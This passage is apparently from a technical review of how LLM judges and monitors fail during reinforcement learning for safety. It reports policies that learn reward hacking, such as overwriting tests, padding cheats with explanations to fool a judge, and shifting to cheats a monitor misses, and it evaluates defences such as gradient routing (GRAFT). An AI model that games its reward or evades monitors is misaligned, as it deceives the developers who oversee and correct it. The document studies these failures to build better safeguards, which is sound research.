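REFORM found more false alarms than the methods Pathmanathan and Huang compared it with, but it was only about as good at finding false passes, the errors that safety training most needs to catch. Its new labels are also a risk because nobody checks them by hand. The software assumes that a response from the first policy is good and one from the second is bad. Both policies learned from the same preference data as the reward model, so if the annotators overlooked some kind of harm, all three models may miss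 it too. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest collecting human labels for the new responses, which would reduce this risk.

### Combining or updating judges

An ensemble scores each response with several judges and uses their average or lowest score as the reward. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. An ensemble cannot correct an error that all of its judges make.

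Adding a second judge helps much less when both judges make the same errors. In Lee and colleagues' tests, WildGuard also missed 16 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev confidently passed, so requiring both judges to be confident would have cut these misses by only about half. If the judges' errors had been independent, it would have cut them by almost 90%.

Training can increase the overlap between judges' mistakes. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems and penalised responses that a large judge, Qwen3-235B, flagged as cheating. In three of the runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% as the policy learned to evade it. Three other large judges, not used in training, lost 30% to 34% of their accuracy on the same responses, so an ensemble of all four would have ended up closer to a single judge than to four independent ones.

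Replacing the judge with a more capable one worked better. All four judges had similar accuracy on a fixed test before training, but the policy trained with the strongest judge, GLM 5.1, solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for the policy trained with Qwen3-235B. Wong and colleagues caution that four judges are too few to establish a trend, and none of them was small.

During training, the policy's responses drift away from those the judge was trained on. Ackermann and colleagues mention regularly updating the judge with data from the current policy as one solution, but a costly one. Most of the cost is in the labels. If another model supplies them cheaply but makes the same mistakes as the judge, each update will reinforce those mistakes. Retraining can also create weaknesses. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small mathematics judge, it became more accurate overall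 but much more likely to accept a lone symbol as a correct answer.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses only about a hundred labels to correct a judge's biases and overconfidence. The judge is a language model that answers multiple-choice questions with a probability for each option. With this judge as the reward, a policy improved without any reference answers, but on the 1,758 training problems that the starting policy mostly failed, it improved less than with an answer key. Lyu and colleagues also saw exploitation only on hard problems.

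### What to do with flagged responses

Developers can use a judge only as a monitor, rather than as the source of the reward. The reward then comes from elsewhere, and the monitor flags responses that earned it in an unacceptable way. In safety training, the reward might be a helpfulness score and the monitor a guard model. Developers can penalise flagged responses, drop them from the update, or confine what the policy learns from them to a part of the model that will later be deleted.

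As an example, suppose that eight responses to a programming task include six cheats that the monitor catches, one cheat that it misses, and one honest attempt that fails. Each cheat earns 1 point and the honest attempt earns 0. A penalty cancels the reward for the six flagged cheats. The table gives the resulting advantages.

| Response | Penalise | Drop | Confine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six flagged cheats | −0.38 | no update | +1.51, removable part only |
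| One missed cheat | +2.65 | +1.00 | +1.51, whole trainable part |
| One honest failure | −0.38 | −1.00 | −1.51, whole trainable part |

The missed cheat is reinforced in every column. A penalty reinforces it most, because it is then the only success in its group, and the penalty discourages the honest failure as much as the flagged cheats. Dropping the flagged responses leaves only the honest failure and the missed cheat, which has the higher reward. In the last column, both kinds of cheat have the same advantage, so training doesn't push the policy from the kind the monitor catches toward the kind it misses.

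### How accurate a penalty's monitor must be

Wong and colleagues ran each of their programming experiments with ten random seeds. A solution earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for running, but the policy could cheat by replacing the tests with its own. With the basic penalty of 3 points, most runs still ended in cheating, whether the monitor was Qwen3-235B or a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations.

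Their figures imply a minimum accuracy for the monitor. Let a be the share of its verdicts that are right, s the share of honest attempts that succeed and P the penalty. If the monitor errs at random, cheating earns 3.5 − aP on average, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − (1 − a)P. Honesty pays better when

(2a − 1) · P > 3 · (1 − s)

With a penalty of P = 3 and a solve rate of s = 35%, about the rate in these runs when cheating began to rise sharply, the monitor has to be right more than 82.5% of the time. Doubling the penalty lowers this requirement to about 66%. Keeping the original penalty and raising the solve rate to 50% lowers it to 75%, which is one reason to train on easier problems.

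Wong and colleagues' results broadly agree. Heavier penalties, more sensitive monitors and easier problems all reduced cheating. Without a monitor, every run on the hard set ended in cheating, compared with 60% on the easy set. But when the penalty was twice the usual weight and rose with the monitor's score, 40% of runs broke down and the policy wrote only incorrect solutions.

The formula is too optimistic for real monitors, because their errors aren't random. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time, with random errors, did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Against the real judge, the policy learned to surround its cheating with explanations. An explanation followed the code in 29% of cheating responses, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs.

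Dropping responses flagged by a probe stopped the policy from shifting its internal activations to avoid detection, but the policy still found cheats that the probe had never detected. When the large judge was the monitor, dropping flagged responses worked no better than penalising them.

Combining a stronger judge, a more sensitive threshold and easier questions worked much better. In a medical chat task, where the policy earned half marks for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the combination reduced such agreement by 23.2 percentage points compared with no monitor, to the level of a policy trained without that loophole, and did not reduce accuracy. In a task on writing biographies, the same changes cut the rate of invented facts by 86.2 points, while the original judge had not reduced it at all. The medical task is the most relevant of the three because false medical reassurance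 is close to what a safety judge should catch, but the judges were again large. A more sensitive threshold also means more false alarms, which in safety training could lead to over-refusal.

### Confining what the policy learns

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, developed the third option, called GRAFT. They add two sets of new neurons to the policy and train only those. An unflagged response updates both sets. A flagged response keeps its reward but updates only the second set, with double weight. After training, the developer deletes the second set, along with whatever the policy learned there. Because the first set will have to work alone, it also gets some separate training on tasks where cheating isn't possible.

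Ward, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that it could solve honestly or by three kinds of cheating, only one of which the monitor recognised. When they penalised flagged responses, the policy switched to another kind, which it used in about 26% of its responses. The monitor would have detected no cheating. With GRAFT, the policy cheated in up to 38% of responses during training, always in the way the monitor could catch. After the researchers deleted the second set of neurons, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero, and the policy's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

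Routing was essential to this result. A policy with the same two sets of neurons, but in which every response updated both, still cheated in about 22% of responses after the deletion. Part of the explanation, given in the table, is that a policy already earning its reward from one kind of cheat gains nothing by finding another. This can't be the full explanation, because in some toy tasks with a 135-million-parameter model, the policy used undetectable cheats throughout training and the deletion still removed most of them. Ward and colleagues suggest that the second set of neurons may absorb a general tendency to cheat, but they call their evidence weak.

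GRAFT often improved performance on the intended task less than a penalty did, since useful skills can end up in the deleted neurons. If the policy comes to cheat in every response, it has no honest successes left to learn from. Without the separate practice, performance in two of the six toy tasks fell almost to zero. All the monitors in the reinforcement learning runs were simple rules with one clear blind spot, so it is unclear how well GRAFT would work with a language model judge, whose errors are scattered.

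*Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes a version of gradient routing that doesn't need labelled examples. It prepares one of two parts added to the model with a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations associated with cheating, so that the updates from cheating responses collect in that part. This suppressed about 63% of the cheating, well short of the near-perfect results with labels.

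Using GRAFT for safety would mean rewarding the policy for helpfulness and letting it learn to give harmful answers, while planning to remove that behavior later by deletion. A guard model that misses some harm would do less damage here than as a reward, because training would not reward the policy for shifting to harmful answers the guard misses. But until the deletion, the developer would have a model trained to help with dangerous requests. Confirming that the deletion had worked would also require a check other than the same guard model.

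## How can a judge be checked before and during training?

Developers usually choose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of labelled responses. That accuracy does not reliably predict how well a policy will turn out when trained with the judge. It predicted results well in one study of phone agents, but elsewhere less accurate judges sometimes trained better policies. Developers therefore also need labels on the policy's own responses, test runs with more than one seed, and people to read the responses that the judge passes.

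### Accuracy and training results

The phone study gives the strongest evidence that a more accurate judge leads to better training results. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to operate Android apps. When a rule-based checker with 94.6% accuracy supplied the reward, the trained model's success rate was 54.6%. They also tested three judges, all large models. The judge with 92.2% accuracy led to a success rate of 45.4%, and the two with 88.8% accuracy led to 42.6% and 39.9%. The rule-based checker's result may be inflated, since the environment's own checker also measured success. Of the two equally accurate judges, the one with fewer false passes led to the higher success rate, but the two tied on the full task set at the final checkpoint.

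Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* that a more accurate judge did not necessarily lead to better training results. They trained policies of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, with Qwen2.5-3B or gpt-oss-20b checking each response against a rubric. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the response met, and gpt-oss-120b graded the trained policies.

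One comparison changed only the form of the judge's verdict, from true/false to a rating from 0 to 10. Giving ratings made gpt-oss-20b less accurate in all four combinations of policy and subject, yet policies trained with its ratings scored higher than those trained with its true/false verdicts in seven of eight test comparisons. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the policies trained with ratings scored higher in only three of eight.

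The accuracy figures are rough. The correct labels came from three larger models instead of people. A rating that was one point off counted as 90% right, so the two formats were scored on different scales. Many of the differences in test scores were no larger than the variation between runs.

### Counting tied rewards

Zhang and colleagues explain the advantage of ratings by counting ties. Their reward tie rate is the share of response pairs in a group with equal rewards, averaged over groups. Their group uniformity rate is the share of groups in which every reward is the same, so GRPO learns nothing from them. If six of eight responses earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0, 15 of the 28 pairs tie, a rate of 53.6%, but the group is not uniform. With a 0/1 reward, the lowest possible tie rate for eight responses is 12/28, or 43%, which occurs when half of them pass.

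Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and the uniformity rate in seven. But the tie rate doesn't reliably predict results, as these four set-ups for the Qwen3-1.7B policy show. The last column gives the score on a test from outside the training data. All figures are percentages.

| Subject | Judge | Instructions | Tied pairs | Uniform groups | Test score |
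|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | gpt-oss-20b | Explain, then decide | 34.8 | 6.2 | 26.1 |
| Medicine | gpt-oss-20b | Decide only | 69.4 | 38.8 | 26.2 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-3B | One criterion per call | 26.3 | 2.6 | 55.8 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-3B | All criteria in one call | 63.6 | 33.8 | 54.7 |

In medicine, six times as many groups were uniform, and the score didn't fall. In science, checking all the criteria at once produced 13 times as many uniform groups, and the score fell by about a point. Checking them together also made the small judge more lenient, which could explain the drop just as well.

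Counting ties is still useful because it requires no labels. Before training, a developer can sample eight responses from the policy to each of a few hundred prompts and score them with the judge. The result applies only to that policy. When Lee and colleagues used Jev's probability as the reward, 70% to 75% of the groups on harmful prompts carried no signal for their Llama policy, but only 40% did for their Qwen policy, although the version of Jev also differed. A reference judge can help show whether the uniform groups consist of good refusals or harmful answers.

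### Accurate judges that teach slowly

A judge can rank every response correctly and still train a policy slowly if its scores are too close together. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the time that training needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount. The bound depends on reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's reward and the mean reward for its prompt. It is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by eight doubles the bound.

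One experiment tested the idea by training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using the reward model ArmoRM's scores as the measure of true quality. One reward kept ArmoRM's ranking but compressed its scores, which gave it perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11. Five ordinary reward models ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly, but had higher variances of 0.31 to 0.63. The compressed reward improved true quality more slowly than less accurate models did.

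After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the squeezed reward, which Razin and colleagues built to make this point. A combined measure of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Accuracy mattered more later in training, when true quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect rewards and could fall.

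High variance alone doesn't make a good judge. Of four public reward models, one with 2 billion parameters had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest rise in its own score. But the model was inaccurate, and true quality didn't rise as much.

These results may apply less strongly to GRPO. The main experiments used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. GRPO does, which widens small differences between scores. With GRPO, low variance should therefore matter mainly when scores are exactly equal, or so close that their order depends on noise.

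Other statistics have yet to prove better than accuracy on the policy's own responses. Wang screened eight candidates on eight pairings of policy and judge. The best one measures how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with the judge's score. Its correlation with the depth of exploitation was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC. Wang then committed to that statistic and tested it on three new judges. AUC ranked all three correctly, while the new statistic got one pair wrong. This is weak evidence, because a random guess would rank three judges correctly one time in six.

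### Checks before training

The most useful labels are on responses from the starting policy. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on public response pairs and another only on pairs from the policy. The first ranked 76.2% of the public pairs correctly but only 58.7% of the policy's pairs. The second ranked 63.0% of the public pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs correctly. A developer who compared them on the public data would have picked the model that was worse at ranking the policy's responses. The same sample of responses can also be used for an exposure audit like the one by Lyu and colleagues, which took 4,000 responses, about 5% of a training run.

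False passes and false alarms need separate estimates because they push the policy towards different faults. Both also need a breakdown by harm category and language, since an average can hide a category in which the judge misses most of the harm. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, for example, found judges much less reliable on regulated advice than on violence. This breakdown requires a large sample. Lee and colleagues suspected a problem on health prompts, but their human audit of 200 responses contained only 34 health items, too few for a separate estimate.

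These estimates hold only for one version of the judge and one prompt, so the developer should fix both before training. The prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Zhang and colleagues moved the explanation after the verdict, using the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and the 3-billion-parameter judge, and scores rose from 37.1% to 41.4% on one science test and from 30.2% to 34.6% on the other. Keeping the original order but switching to the much larger gpt-oss-20b as the judge gave 38.3% and 33.4%.

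Lee and colleagues' validation stages require repeating the tests on fixed responses if the judge's version changes, which cost them only 14 cents. They kept their old threshold because choosing it again would have moved it from 0.93 to 0.86 based on one or two examples. To report the set-up, a developer can use the Judge Card or the framework that Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) present in *LLJ Cards*.

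### How many labels are enough

Suppose people find 300 harmful responses from the starting policy, and the judge flags every one. The false-pass rate could still be close to 1%. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false pass in 300 independent cases is (1 − f)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

so the 95% upper limit is 0.99%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of cases. Splitting the 300 evenly across ten harm categories leaves 30 in each, and a clean result in one category then rules out only rates above 9.5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmful responses without a miss.

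Finding the harmful responses takes more work than these numbers suggest. In the first 50 steps of Lee and colleagues' runs, Qwen3Guard labelled 8% to 21% of responses to harmful prompts unsafe. At those rates, someone would have to read roughly 1,400 to 3,900 responses to collect 300 harmful ones. Using another judge to pick out responses that are likely to be harmful saves time, but it leaves out harm that both judges miss.

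### Estimating the real rate of harm

Once the developer knows a judge's error rates, the share of responses it flags can be turned into an estimate of the share that are harmful. Let θ be the true harm rate, s the judge's sensitivity (another name for recall) and c its specificity (the share of harmless responses it passes). The share flagged, p, has two parts, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out:

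p = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which dates from 1978:

θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 3% of responses, with a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.98. The estimated true rate of unsafe responses is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.89 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01/0.87, or 1.15%, so about two thirds of the flags are false alarms. Jev's sensitivity could be at most about 0.89, given the unsafe responses it missed with high confidence in Lee and colleagues' test.

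When harm is rare, the estimated harm rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. A true specificity of 0.975 would imply a harm rate of 0.58%, while 0.985 would imply 1.71%. Estimating specificity to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 labelled harmless responses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval to report with the estimated harm rate.

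The formula also fails when the judge flags fewer responses than expected from false alarms alone. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI peer review, used a classifier with a specificity of 91/94, or 0.968, and set the estimate to zero when fewer than 3.2% of items were flagged. With that specificity, the 3% in the example would become zero.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the judge is weak, meaning that s + c − 1 is small. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns and flagged nothing in one data set. With such a judge, a flag rate of zero is almost no evidence that the defects are rare.

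### Why the correction drifts

The correction assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they can change as training changes the policy's responses. Suppose the true harm rate stays at 1.15% while the policy shifts towards harm that the judge tends to miss, halving its sensitivity to 0.445. The judge then flags 2.5% of responses. With the old error rates, the formula gives a harm rate of 0.56%, about half the true rate.

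The estimate can also go wrong when responses become easier to judge. If the policy gives more plain refusals, the judge may raise fewer false alarms. Suppose specificity rises to 0.99 while sensitivity and the true harm rate stay the same. The judge then flags 2.0% of responses, and the old correction brings the estimate almost to zero.

One of Lee and colleagues' WildGuard runs suggests that a judge's sensitivity can change a lot during training. Early in the run, WildGuard confidently passed 10% of the responses that gpt-oss-120b labeled harmful, so its sensitivity by those labels was at most 0.90. Late in the run, it confidently passed 66%, so its sensitivity was at most 0.34. A developer therefore needs new labels from later checkpoints, and should treat a corrected rate based on the starting policy as out of date once the policy has changed much.

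### Checks during training

A short training run with each candidate judge can reveal differences that don't show up when the judges label a fixed set of responses. *Judging the Judges* (2026) changed only the judge between runs, and the trained policies scored from 29.6% to 33.9% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 25.7% for the untrained policy. The 4.3-point gap between the best and worst judges was slightly larger than the 3.9-point gain from training with the worst one.

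Each test needs several seeds. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge in Lee and colleagues' Llama runs, HarmBench attacks succeeded 4.0% of the time at step 100 with one seed and 73.0% with the other. In Wang's runs with the smaller policy and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, one of four seeds passed the halfway mark of exploitation, at step 119. The other three did not reach it in 150 to 250 steps. If one run in four goes wrong, two runs will both be clean 56% of the time.

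Reference judges from different model families than the training judge should then score several checkpoints from each run. Zhang and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b as the training judge and gpt-oss-120b as the grader, so a shared preference could have raised some scores. It is better to use two references, since the pair Lee and colleagues used agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.56 to 0.62. Under their protocol, the developer changes the judge or the form of the reward if the main reference's labels show a significant rise in harmful responses that the training judge confidently passed. If only the second reference's labels show a significant rise, people audit the responses. The developer should also decide beforehand which checkpoint will count, since the more precise phone judge was ahead only when each run was represented by its best checkpoint.

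People need to read a sample of the responses the judge passed, because reference judges can miss the same harmful responses. A simple random sample would be mostly refusals. A stratified sample instead takes a set number from each group, such as refusals, full answers, and passes that a reference judge flags. The developer then weights each group's harm rate by its share of all responses.

Lee and colleagues' audit shows why the weighting matters. People read 15 refusals and 83 full answers that both Jev and Qwen3Guard had rated safe, and found two harmful responses, or 2% of the sample. Refusals made up 94.5% of such responses in training, and reweighting the sample to match that share lowered the estimated harm rate to 0.1%. This estimate depends on refusals being harmless. Fifteen examples can't establish that, because they are compatible with a harm rate of up to 18%. The assumption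 is reasonable for plain refusals but riskier for responses that open with a refusal and then comply.

Samples that favour difficult cases also leave many responses unresolved. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) had two people label 240 responses, including extra ones on which automatic judges disagreed. After discussion, 108 were still ambiguous or only partly harmful. On the other 132, Llama Guard matched the human label 102 times and GPT-4o 103 times. Because the sample favoured responses that judges disagreed on, these figures don't estimate accuracy on ordinary output.

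### Warning signs

A developer can detect several signs of exploitation without knowing which responses are good. The table lists signs that appeared in training runs and what a developer needs to detect them.

| Sign | Where it appeared | What it takes to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Responses grow much longer | *Judging the Judges* | Training logs |
| Answers turn into symbols or gibberish | Huang and colleagues | Reading a few responses |
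| Headings and bullet points spread | Su | Reading a few responses |
| The judge's written assessments shrink | Kenton and colleagues | The judge's output |
| Reward jumps after a long slow stretch | Liu, Yu and colleagues | Training logs |
| Refusals rise on harmless prompts | Lee and colleagues | Prompts already known to be harmless |
| Reward rises while a reference judge's scores fall | Huang and colleagues | A second judge |
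| The judge accepts more answers, but accuracy doesn't rise | Wang | Correct answers |

The signs in the logs are easy to track, but they can have harmless causes. In *Judging the Judges*, training all of a policy's weights led to responses averaging 2,930 characters, while training only an adapter led to an average of 1,058. The two policies scored almost the same, so the extra length did no measurable damage to the score. A jump in reward could likewise mean the policy has learned something useful.

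Comparing the judge's acceptance rate with the policy's accuracy is more conclusive. In Wang's runs, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 57% of the smaller policy's answers to new problems at first and 91% later, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Safety training has no answer key, so the nearest equivalent is to have people label responses to the same held-out prompts at several checkpoints.

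Accuracy on training samples can mislead, even when it is measured with true labels. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's accuracy on its training samples rose from 23% to 47%, but the accuracy of its most likely answers to new problems stayed at 33%. Training on true labels produced much the same pattern. Wang's checks at step 50 suggest that most of the early rise came from the policy sampling its usual answers more consistently. A safety policy could look better for the same reason, so the developer should compare checkpoints on held-out prompts, using both the policy's most likely responses and random samples.
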